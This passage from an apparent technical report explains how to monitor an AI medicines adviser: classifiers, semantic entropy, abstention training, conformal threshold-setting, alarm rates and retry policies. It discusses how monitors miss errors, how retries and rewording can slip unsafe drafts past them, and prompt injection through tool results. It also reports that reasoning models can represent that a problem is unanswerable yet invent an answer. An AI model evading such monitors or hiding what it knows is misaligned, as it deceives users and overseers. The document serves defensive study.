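The detector's cumulative risk score can never fall, so small risks add up. A harmless answer with a risk of 0.002 at every token reaches the alarm threshold of 0.5 after about 350 tokens. On one of the two test sets, most false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe answers. An operator should therefore test such a detector on answers as long as those its own system produces.

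These tests concern harmful content, such as instructions for dangerous acts. A wrong dosing interval in a polite, helpful-sounding answer is a different kind of error, so a classifier for medicines advice needs training and testing on drafts that pharmacists have labelled.

A second language model is more flexible, because the operator can give it written criteria and ask for reasons, but its verdict is also a generated answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to judge whether an answer declined to give a definite reply. This is a much easier question than whether a dose is safe, but the small model was right for only 88% of the answers in a hand-labelled sample. Like the primary model, a second model can follow a stray instruction in the text it reads.

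Several models may check advice better than one. He and Yu tested panels of models on proposed changes to computer infrastructure. Each model had a different role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some roles could veto a change. A single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while a panel approved 0.3% with a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. He and Yu were testing their own prototype, and they based the results on 500 scenarios, leaving out the ambiguous ones. Real advice contains many ambiguous cases, so a panel's error rate there could be much higher.

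The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose three models each approve 18.5% of unsafe drafts, and the system releases a draft only if all three approve it. If their errors are independent, 0.185³, or about 0.6%, of unsafe drafts get through. If all three approve the same unsafe drafts, 18.5% get through. He and Yu assume that errors are highly correlated between models from the same family unless there is evidence otherwise.

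### Token probabilities and repeated samples

As the primary model writes, it assigns each word a probability, which a monitor can use with little extra computation. In the earlier dosing example, the model gave "two" a probability of only 0.1, and software could flag any draft in which a number or drug name had such a low probability. But a low probability may only reflect a choice of wording, because the model may divide its probability between "four hours", "4 hours" and "240 minutes". Where the operator should set the alarm threshold depends partly on whether an external verifier separates safe from unsafe drafts better than these probabilities do.

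Repeated sampling gets around the problem of wording. According to the history in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), SelfCheckGPT looked for contradictions between repeated answers in 2023. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in the same year. It measures how much the answers differ in meaning, and Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can detect some fabricated answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of fabricated or unsupported statements (hallucinations), still includes it. The calculation has three steps:

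1. Ask the primary model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if a separate language model finds that each implies the other.
3. Add up the probability p of each group and calculate H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose seven out of ten answers give a minimum gap of four hours, two give six hours and one gives two hours. With equal weights, the groups have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and H is about 0.80. H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.3 if they all differed, and a high value suggests that each answer is a guess.

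Low semantic entropy shows only that a model's sampled answers agree. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a pilot test with a small Llama 3 model on a set of reading questions. For about 12% of its hallucinations, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, so it appeared certain by this measure. The proposed remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain.

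Semantic entropy also gives every draft answer to a question the same score. In this example, a draft with a four-hour gap and one with a two-hour gap both get 0.80. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to individual claims. It checks whether each of 25 further answers supports, contradicts or does not address a claim, then calculates the entropy of the results. Of the ten dosing answers here, seven support the four-hour claim and three contradict it, so its entropy is 0.61. One supports the two-hour claim and nine contradict it, so its entropy is 0.33. The dangerous two-hour claim gets the lower score because nearly all the answers contradict it. A monitor that checks individual drafts should therefore count contradictions as well.

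The method also takes a lot of computation. Ten extra answers per question would mean 100,000 a day for the illustrative adviser, plus the comparisons between them. Kossen and colleagues responded in 2024 with semantic entropy probes, which are designed to give a similar signal, and later detectors apply simple classifiers to longer answers. Both save computing time, but a probe that only reproduces semantic entropy will, like semantic entropy itself, miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

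### Letting the model abstain

The operator can also instruct the primary model to abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer when it can't give a reliable one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that recognising a wrong answer and recognising an unanswerable question require different signals, so one uncertainty threshold cannot do both. For example, a model may confidently calculate an insulin dose even when data needed for the calculation are missing.

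Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether 20 models would abstain, or decline to answer, on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give her dog and states the vet's prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a medical set called MediQ. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

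Two models further trained in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they came from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, or made up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally represent that a problem has no solution without stating this in their answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests but did not solve the problem.

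That benchmark tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models that newer systems have since replaced, so its scores are no guide to current ones. Some of its conclusions have held up better. Like that benchmark, *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models and stronger reasoners were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist, and reports that a model's behaviour on these questions reliably indicates its behaviour on questions about rare real things. Operators could test a medicines adviser the same way, by asking about invented drugs and counting how often it makes up a dose.

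Training can improve abstention considerably. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value c for abstaining. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is below c. This is the earlier rule for withholding an answer, with 1 − c in place of L_s / L_w.

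Ordinary training with these rewards can fail. With c at 0.4, one small model learned to abstain from every training problem. The signal that should correct this behaviour shrinks as abstention approaches 100%, so the model stays stuck. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) ln(probability of success) + c ln(1 − probability of error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the pressure to solve problems remains. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points, but the model abstained on at least 73% of the problems. On AbstentionBench, the same setting scored an F1 of 0.677, against 0.590 for a standard model of the same size.

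These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the training was on mathematics. The highest value of c in those tests was 0.8, which treats a wrong answer as five times as bad as abstaining. The cold-remedy question, where a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as abstaining, would need a c of 0.98.

A model can also recognise a question and still choose the wrong response. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, tested small models that choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Each input appears in four versions. In two, its category has its own option, and in the other two it belongs under a fallback such as "Other". Within each pair, the instructions define the fallback in two equivalent ways, once by listing the categories it covers and once by excluding those with their own options. A model passes an input only if it chooses correctly in all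 four versions. Pass rates ranged from 18.2% to 81.0% across four models and three datasets.

One model correctly classified 329 of 500 questions in a separate task. When the instructions defined the fallback as the choice for any category not listed, the model chose correctly for 97.9% of those 329 questions if their category was listed, but for only 23.1% if it was not. Even when given the correct category, another model chose the fallback in only 14.8% of the cases that required it.

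Ordinary code can make this part of the decision. When the first model only classified the question and a fixed rule chose the option, it was right in both situations for 65.8% of inputs, up from 21.0% when it chose directly. Its classification errors still sent 22.8% of inputs to the fallback unnecessarily. Xie and colleagues did not test free-text advice, but their result supports having the model identify the type of question there too, and having code look up the safe state in the operator's table.

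### Coverage, cost and verification

| Check | Coverage | Cost | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on a record | Only what has a field and a written rule | Little computing, but much expert time | Engineers can prove that the code follows the rules, and pharmacists can review the rules |
| Classifier or second model | Any text, but weaker on unfamiliar errors | One or more extra model runs per draft | Only by measurement on labelled drafts, repeated after every change of model |
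| The primary model's own signals | Any answer, but not consistent errors | Almost nothing for token probabilities, and 10 to 25 extra answers for repeated sampling | Only by measurement, with no protection from errors the model makes confidently |

Fixed rules are the only monitors that come close to the checks in a Simplex design, but they cover the least. Suppose 60 of the illustrative adviser's 100 unsafe drafts a day contain a wrong dose or interval, and the other 40 omit a warning or misjudge a symptom. Perfect dosing rules would have a detection rate of 60% and would catch none of the other 40. For those, the operator needs a classifier or second model, whose detection rate nobody can prove in advance.

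The primary model's own signals are useful for raising additional alarms, but they should not cancel one. If the rules reject advice with a two-hour gap, that advice should stay blocked even if the model gives the same answer ten times. The signals come from the model being checked, and a monitor must not fail together with what it monitors.

An operator can also restrict what the primary model can write. If every answer about doses must use a record and a template, the rules cover all those answers, and the less certain checks apply only to the remaining text. Users lose some of the flexibility of a generative model, mostly in answers where a single wrong number could injure them.

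## Setting the alarm threshold

A classifier gives each draft a risk score, such as 0.03 or 0.62, rather than the pass or failure that a fixed rule returns. The operator has to choose the alarm threshold, which is the score at which the system acts. Because the scores of safe and unsafe drafts overlap, lowering the threshold to catch more unsafe drafts usually means flagging more safe ones too.

### Why most alarms are false

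Suppose the illustrative medicines adviser can run its monitor at two settings. The sensitive setting has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while the quiet setting has rates of 70% and 1%. The adviser still produces 100 unsafe and 9,900 safe drafts a day.

| Per day | Sensitive setting | Quiet setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Safe drafts flagged | 495 | 99 |
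| All alarms | 585 | 169 |
| Unsafe drafts missed | 10 | 30 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 41% |

At the sensitive setting, about 85% of the alarms are false, although the monitor is wrong about only one safe draft in 20. Safe drafts outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and π the share of drafts that are unsafe, the share of alarms that are correct is

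dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

The same monitor's alarms would be correct 95% of the time on a test set in which half the drafts are unsafe, but less than 2% of the time in a service where one draft in 1,000 is unsafe. Psychologists call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by AI systems, therefore calculates the share of correct alarms on the realistic assumption that 8% of cases are harmful. None of the models it tested balanced missed cases and false alarms well enough for reliable use.

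A threshold can be right even when a high share of its alarms are false. With the penalties from the cold-remedy question (100 for a wrong answer and 2 for no answer), the sensitive setting totals 10 × 100 + 585 × 2 = 2,170 a day and the quiet one 30 × 100 + 169 × 2 = 3,338, compared with 10,000 with no monitor. The sensitive setting stops 20 more unsafe drafts and withholds 416 more drafts in total, so it is better whenever a wrong answer is more than about 21 times as bad as no answer. The calculation changes if a pharmacist has to look at every alarm, because the sensitive setting raises 49 an hour and the quiet one 14.

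### Choosing the threshold from labelled answers

The operator has to estimate these rates from examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this that comes with a statistical guarantee.

Their monitor works while the primary model is still writing. After each step, which can be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply, a verifier scores how safe the output looks so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold λ, so whether an answer sets off the alarm depends only on its lowest score. If the four sentences of an answer score 0.95, 0.91, 0.38 and 0.80 and λ is 0.40, the alarm comes at the third sentence, and the higher score afterwards doesn't cancel it.

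The false alarm risk is the probability that this happens to a safe answer:

R(λ) = P(the score falls below λ at some step, given that the answer is safe).

Raising λ can only increase this risk. To choose λ, the operator collects finished answers, has experts label them, and keeps the n safe ones as a calibration set. For any candidate λ, the monitor would flag some share R̂(λ) of that set. The method, known as conformal risk control, takes the largest λ for which

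n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest false alarm rate the operator will accept. If the monitor flags k of the n answers, the left side is simply (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 500 safe answers and a limit of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 0.05 × 501 = 25.05, so the threshold may flag at most 24 answers. In practice the operator sorts the 500 answers by their lowest score and sets λ equal to the 25th from the bottom, which leaves 24 below it if no scores are tied.

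The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next answer. If a new safe answer comes from the same source as the other 500, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the lowest 25 places, which has a probability of 25/501, or 4.99%. This argument works for any scoring method, however poor.

The 5% limit applies to the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which uses the same kind of bound, points out that the threshold from a particular set can produce a rate above the limit without contradicting the guarantee. With a set of 500 answers, the chance that the true false alarm rate is above 5% is about 47%. Nine times out of ten, the rate is between 3.5% and 6.7%, or about 350 to 660 false alarms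 a day for the adviser.

Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version. For each λ, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate and takes the largest λ whose bound is within the limit. The true rate then stays within the limit for at least, say, 95% of possible calibration sets. An exact binomial calculation at that confidence allows 16 flagged answers out of 500 instead of 24, and the bound Schirmer and colleagues use is slightly stricter still. The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that flags fewer safe drafts also flags fewer unsafe ones, so in a medicines adviser the stricter version lets more unsafe drafts through.

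### How well the simple threshold works

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on wrong answers and on harmful ones. For wrong answers, they used MATH, a set of mathematics problems of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model, trained to judge each step of a solution, scored the answers. For harmful answers, they used two datasets. One contained conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and the published classifier Llama Guard scored these. The other, FineHarm, contained single exchanges, which were scored by a small classifier trained for that purpose.

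The false alarm rate stayed within its limit in all these tests, as the theory guarantees. The detection rate depended on the verifier. It came close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard, which had not been trained for that task.

The main competing method was *E-valuator* (2025), a sequential hypothesis test. After each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failed answer than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/ε, which is 20 for a 5% limit. Unlike a single threshold, it uses the whole history of scores, but it needs a separate trained estimator for every step, and errors in those estimates can invalidate the guarantee. With Mistral, the basic version exceeded both the 5% and 10% limits. A second version, which sets the cut-off using additional successful answers, stayed within its limits. It caught about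 as many wrong solutions as the stricter threshold method, but more of the harmful conversations and fewer of the FineHarm cases.

The simple thresholds raised the alarm earlier than the sequential tests. Schirmer and colleagues measure detection delay as the share of an answer's steps that the monitor has processed when it correctly raises an alarm. An alarm at the fifth sentence of a ten-sentence answer has a delay of 0.5. On the mathematics problems, the delay was about half the solution for the simple thresholds and much longer for the sequential tests. Delay matters most when users see the text as the model writes it. If the system holds back the whole draft until the check is complete, an early alarm saves only computing time. The measure leaves out unsafe answers that the monitor misses, so a monitor that catches only the obvious cases can have a short delay.

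Another experiment compared the verifier with the primary model's own token probabilities, which require no second model. Schirmer and colleagues scored each step of Mistral's solutions by the probability of its least likely token. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, the verifier detected over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities detected about half. Few services could accept that limit, which would mean 2,970 false alarms a day for the illustrative adviser. Still, the difference in detection is large enough to justify paying for a separate verifier where wrong answers are dangerous.

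### Good ranking, poor alarm

Developers often judge such a verifier by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A verifier with a high AUROC, such as 0.92, may still be useless at the threshold an operator can use in practice.

Suppose 8% of the adviser's safe drafts, or 792 a day, discuss several drugs at once, and the classifier scores these as riskier than every unsafe draft and all other safe drafts as less risky. Its AUROC is exactly 0.92. A false alarm limit of 5% forces the threshold to lie among those 792 drafts, above all the unsafe ones, so the monitor catches no unsafe drafts, although it would catch all of them with a limit of 8%.

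Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a case almost as extreme. A monitor read the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model working as an agent with software tools, to predict whether the agent would obey an instruction planted in one tool result. The monitor's AUROC over individual attempts was 0.922, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

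Gao had required at least 40 such cases, and this test had fewer, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient. The test also covered only one model and one kind of attack. In two larger tests, the monitors were more useful but still weaker than you would expect from their AUROC. One monitor identified high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.957. It detected 64% and 74% of them at thresholds meant to give 5% and 10% false alarms. The actual false alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.3%, so the thresholds were stricter than necessary, partly because Gao had only 69 safe examples for calibration. The other monitor predicted when a model would refuse a request. Its AUROC was 0.935, and its detection rates at the same target false alarm rates were 72% and 78%.

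Some of the gap in the planted-instruction test comes from how Gao counts false alarms. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a safe case counted as a false alarm if even one attempt looked suspicious. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator therefore has to decide whether the false-alarm limit applies to a sentence, an answer or a whole conversation, and calibrate the threshold on the same unit. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on whole answers, but under the same assumptions a patient who asks ten questions in one conversation would still have about a 40% chance of at least one needless alarm.

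Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can even lead to the wrong choice. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor only for false alarm rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. Gao calls this result exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt at 5% made detection worse. For a medicines adviser, the useful figure is the detection rate at a false alarm rate the service can tolerate.

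### Misses and averages

A limit on false alarms does not guarantee detection. A monitor that flagged 5% of drafts at random would meet the 5% limit but catch only about 5 of the adviser's 100 unsafe drafts. Real monitors' detection rates also vary widely at similar false alarm rates. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a version of Llama Guard caught 85% of one set of violations with 9% false alarms, but only 54% of planted instructions with 10%. Llama Guard's developers built it to recognise harmful content, and that ability carried over only partly to attacks on agents.

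Schirmer and colleagues show that the operator can limit misses instead. The operator applies the same formula to a calibration set of unsafe answers and takes the smallest λ that satisfies it. With 100 unsafe answers and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most nine. This method does not limit false alarms, and in the mathematics test a low miss rate came with a high false alarm rate.

Unsafe examples are also much harder to collect. The adviser's pharmacists need to label about 505 drafts to find 500 safe ones, but about 10,000 to find 100 unsafe ones. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the general problem that the number of labelled samples needed for a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Pharmacists could write unsafe drafts on purpose, but the guarantee would then apply to the errors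 they invent, which may differ from the model's.

A third possible target is the share of released answers that are unsafe, which is closer to what patients care about. It is 0.11% at the adviser's sensitive setting (10 of 9,415) and 0.31% at the quiet setting (30 of 9,831). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) derives the minimum share of drafts that a system must withhold to meet any such target. If a share μ of drafts is wrong and the operator will accept only a smaller share α among released answers, that minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). To go from 1% of drafts being wrong to 0.1% of released answers, the adviser would have to withhold at least 0.9% of drafts, or 90 a day, even with perfect scores.

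The guarantee applies only to the event in its definition, whichever target the operator chooses. In *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) limit the probability that a model stops writing too early. They state that their certificate does not cover factual errors, and 10.9% of the stopped answers were wrong even with an additional check on correctness.

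A limit on the false alarm rate also applies to the average over all types of question, so the rate for one type can be much higher. Suppose the adviser has a false alarm rate of 3% on 9,000 safe drafts about routine matters and 25% on 900 about children. That makes 270 + 225 = 495 false alarms, or 5% of 9,900, but users who ask about children are about eight times as likely as the others to lose a good answer. In Gao's test with planted instructions, one monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

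Separate thresholds for each type of question would fix this. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits by role for the tool calls of AI agents, and violations stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% through nine successive changes in conditions. But each type then needs its own calibration data. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), one language group had only 12 safe items. The content-moderation system wrongly flagged two of them, which is consistent with a true false alarm rate anywhere from 5% to 45%.

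### New users and new model versions

The argument about the 501 places holds only if the next answer comes from the same source as the other 500. Gao's thresholds, set to limit false alarms to 10%, produced false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks, although neither the model nor the monitor had changed. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 0.2%.

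A new group of users can have a much larger effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier whose smaller version flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. If a tenth of the adviser's questions began to arrive in Hindi and its monitor flagged safe drafts at the Indic rate, 990 safe drafts a day would cause about 678 false alarms, more than the whole service had before. HaloGuard still caught most harmful prompts in those languages, so an operator who tracked only missed harm would not have noticed the problem.

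Other monitors may fail in the opposite way, raising no alarm because they can barely process the language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) warns operators not to take missing alarms as evidence that nothing harmful happened, and advises them to ask vendors for error rates by language and dialect.

A new version of the primary model can break the calibration even if the users stay the same. Suppose each sentence of a safe answer has an independent 1% chance of scoring below λ. A five-sentence answer then has a 4.9% chance of causing a false alarm. If the new version writes ten-sentence answers, that chance rises to 9.6%, and the adviser's false alarms increase from 485 to 947 a day, although the quality of its advice is unchanged.

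Model updates are especially likely to disrupt monitors that read activations, because an update can change the activations themselves. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained such monitors on two small open models, updated the models and ran the old monitors again. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, the detection rate of the monitor for personal information fell by a median of 14 percentage points at a 5% false alarm rate. In a follow-up test, Duan could repair every damaged monitor without new labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones. But an operator has to know that a monitor needs repair, so Duan recommends checking it again after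 any fine-tuning.

Continuously adjusting the threshold helps with only some changes in the data. Kotte tested thresholds that determine whether a model answers or abstains. When the data changed gradually over time, errors exceeded the target in 60% of settings with fixed thresholds, but in only 4% when the threshold was adjusted after each answer. When Kotte applied the thresholds to a different dataset, both approaches failed in 14 of 16 cases. The adjustment also requires knowing whether each released answer was correct, which an advice service seldom learns.

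Recalibrating with new data is a more dependable remedy. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, studied rules that cut a model's reasoning short to save money, with a 5% limit on the loss of questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Rules moved to a different task broke the limit in 18 of 44 cases, and the worst lost 50.8% of the questions. Most failures occurred when the new task needed longer reasoning than the old one. After recalibration on the new task, the average loss was within the limit in all 44 cases.

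That remedy requires a minimum number of examples. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent safe examples, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With only 59, the threshold may flag none of them. Conformal risk control needs 19, but it limits the rate only on average. One of Gao's tests had only 23 safe examples, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as a missing threshold, because a false alarm rate of zero would have looked like a success. If the adviser starts answering in a new language or switches to a new model before pharmacists have labelled enough drafts, it has no valid threshold for those answers. Until it has one, it is safer to give those users the prepared response for their type of question.

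## What happens to a single answer when the alarm fires

At the sensitive setting, the illustrative adviser's monitor raises 585 alarms a day, and 495 of them concern safe drafts. The system has to stop the 90 unsafe drafts without leaving the 495 patients whose drafts were safe without an answer. A Simplex design can respond to an alarm only by handing control to the safety controller. An advice system has more options, because a draft does no harm until someone reads it and most users can wait a few seconds.

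### Five possible responses

The options run from the most specific answer to none at all.

1. **Repair the draft.** This works if the monitor has identified a particular fault and an approved source supplies the correction.
2. **Retry once.** The primary model writes a new draft from the same input. A retry suits an alarm that comes with only a risk score, on a type of question the model usually answers well.
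3. **Use the fallback.** The system releases whatever the operator has prepared for this type of question, such as a leaflet passage.
4. **Pass the case to a person.** This is for questions that no prepared text covers, provided that someone can reply before harm could begin.
5. **Give no answer.** The user still gets a notice that the service can't help, so that they look elsewhere instead of waiting.

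The type of question determines which fallback the system should try first. If a child has swallowed tablets, the system should go straight to the fixed emergency instruction, because a repair or a retry would take time and might still produce a wrong answer. If the question is about a missed dose, the system can try a repair or a retry first.

Repair is safest when the answer began as a structured record. Suppose the dosing rules reject a draft because it gives a gap of two hours between doses. Code can change the gap to the four hours stated in the leaflet and generate the sentence from a template. The code must also run every rule again, because the corrected record may still break another one, such as the daily limit.

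Free text is harder to repair. Microsoft's "groundedness" check for businesses looks for claims that the supplied documents don't support. In one mode it returns the character positions where an unsupported passage starts and ends, so software could delete the passage. But the rest of the answer may depend on a condition in the deleted text, so the monitor has to check the shortened answer as a new draft.

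The monitor's confidence also affects the choice. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a hospital assistant that drafts messages to patients, with a separate layer that allows, blocks, revises or escalates each draft. In one example, a patient feels dizzy after starting a new medicine, and the assistant drafts a reassuring reply that doesn't suggest a clinical review. If the monitor rates the reply unsafe with high confidence, the system blocks or revises it. If the monitor's confidence in its score is low, or the hospital has audited too few cases of this kind, the system holds the reply back and sends the case for priority review. Revising the reply would help little in that situation, because the same monitor would have to judge the revision.

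Malomgré and Simoens also limit the number of cycles of blocking and revising, and the system opens an audit case when it reaches that limit. They tried the design on 15 invented patient messages. At first the system allowed six replies and escalated nine. After two updates to the monitoring rules, it allowed nine, blocked six and escalated none. The trial shows that the software works but provides little evidence about patient safety, because a simple scoring program stood in for a real monitor and the final test used the same 15 messages. Malomgré and Simoens do not claim clinical validity.

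Some deployed systems have no planned response to an alarm. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a Microsoft forum post, describes an assistant that searches a forensic engineering firm's case files. When staff looked up forklift accidents, the factual descriptions triggered a filter for violent content, and the reply failed with a technical error about an aborted stream. A false alarm like this is much less of a nuisance if the operator has written a fallback.

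### Why the system should retry only once

A retry seems harmless because the monitor checks the new draft too. For a hard question, however, repeated retries can defeat a good monitor. Suppose 95% of the primary model's drafts for some question are unsafe, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Each draft then has three possible outcomes:

- It is unsafe and passes: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%.
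- It is safe and passes: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%.
- The monitor flags it: the remaining 85.75%.

If the system writes one draft and withholds it when the alarm fires, the user gets an unsafe answer 9.5% of the time. If it retries until a draft passes, the user always gets an answer, after about seven drafts on average. Unsafe drafts pass twice as often as safe ones, so that answer is unsafe two times in three:

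0.095 / (0.095 + 0.0475) = 0.67.

The monitor is unchanged, but each new draft gives it another chance to miss an error, and few of the drafts are safe.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) argues that operators should limit the share of released answers that are invalid for each question, instead of on average. A high detection rate doesn't keep that share low when nearly every draft is bad.

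Most questions are far easier than this, and a retry works well for them. Suppose 100 of the illustrative adviser's 10,000 daily questions are as hard as the one above, and the other 9,900 produce only five unsafe drafts in total. There are still 100 unsafe drafts and 585 alarms a day. The table uses the penalties from the cold-remedy question, 100 for a wrong answer and 2 for no answer.

| Per day | No retry | One retry | Two retries |
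|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers released | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| Questions left without an answer | 585 | 99 | 64 |
| Total harm | 2,170 | about 2,000 | about 2,600 |

The first retry recovers about 478 good answers and lets through eight more unsafe ones, which is a small improvement overall. The second retry recovers only 27 good answers and lets through another seven unsafe ones. The share of flagged questions that are hard rises from about 15% after one alarm to about 74% after two in a row, so a second alarm is strong evidence that the model can't answer the question and that the system should use the fallback.

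Even one retry does more harm than good if wrong answers are bad enough. In this example, that happens when a wrong answer is more than about 60 times as bad as no answer. An operator could therefore allow a retry for questions about storage and forbid it for questions about insulin.

A patient who gets no answer may also reword the question and ask again, which creates another chance for an unsafe draft to get past the monitor. If the patient asks the hard question three times and the system writes one draft each time, the overall chance of an unsafe answer is 25%. The system should count alarms over the whole conversation and, after the second, give the fallback to any later version of the same question.

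Mohandas proposes a way to identify hard questions before answering them. The system generates drafts one at a time and has an automatic verifier mark each as valid or invalid. After n drafts, a share R̂ of them is invalid. The system accepts the question if

R̂ + √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable share of invalid answers and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict about the question. The square root is a safety margin, which shrinks as the drafts accumulate. If R̂ minus the margin is above ε, the system rejects the question and gives no answer. It also gives no answer if it reaches the maximum number of drafts without a decision. For an accepted question, it generates one further draft and releases that.

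In a test with the model Llama 3.3 70B, ε was 40%, δ was 5% and the maximum was 40 drafts. The procedure accepted all the easy questions and half of the medium ones. It rejected the rest, including all the hard ones, which were underspecified or about future events. The reported average of 9.3 drafts for easy questions is hard to reconcile with the formula, which requires at least 17 drafts to meet a 40% limit, even if all are valid. A medicines adviser would need a far lower limit, and at 1% the formula requires about 32,000 valid drafts for a single question. Testing the question is more useful here as an idea than the procedure is. Pharmacists could sample drafts in advance for common types of question and mark those on which the system should never retry.

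The guarantee also depends on independence. Given the input, each draft must be a separate random sample, unaffected by the ones before it. Mohandas warns that several common settings can break this condition:

- deterministic decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token
- beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations
- caches that several drafts share
- a very low temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is.

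Ten nearly identical drafts then look like ten pieces of evidence when they amount to one. Mohandas suggests sampling at a higher temperature, resetting caches or varying the prompt.

The two-in-three figure depends on the same condition, and on the monitor's errors being independent from draft to draft. If the software produces the same draft again and the monitor returns the same result, a retry only makes the user wait. Including the reason for the first failure in the retry prompt also makes the second draft depend on the first. The second draft may correct the error or repeat it in wording that the monitor fails to flag. The operator has to measure detection separately on revised drafts, because the rate for first drafts may not apply to them.

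### Releasing text before the answer is complete

The system can repair or replace a draft unnoticed only while the user has seen none of it. Many chatbots show text as the model writes it, so the operator has to choose how much to check before the user sees any of the answer. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits 8 seconds to see any of a 400-token answer when the whole answer is checked first, not counting the time for the check.

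| Method | Wait for the first text | What the user may have seen when the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the full answer until the monitor has checked it | 8 seconds | Nothing |
| Release checked chunks of 50 tokens | 1 second | Earlier chunks, each of which passed |
| Show text at once and retract it after an alarm | Almost none | The unsafe text itself |

With the first method, a retry takes another 8 seconds, so the user waits at least 16 seconds. With the second, the answer arrives in eight chunks, and the monitor makes eight decisions about it. The limit on false alarms therefore has to apply to the whole answer, as it does for monitors that score each sentence.

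Microsoft offers the second and third methods to companies that use OpenAI's models through its cloud service. By default, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service collects the text in a buffer, runs its filters on it and releases each chunk that passes. Customers can instead choose an "asynchronous filter", which sends every token immediately while the filters run alongside. If the filters find a violation, the service stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filters will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.
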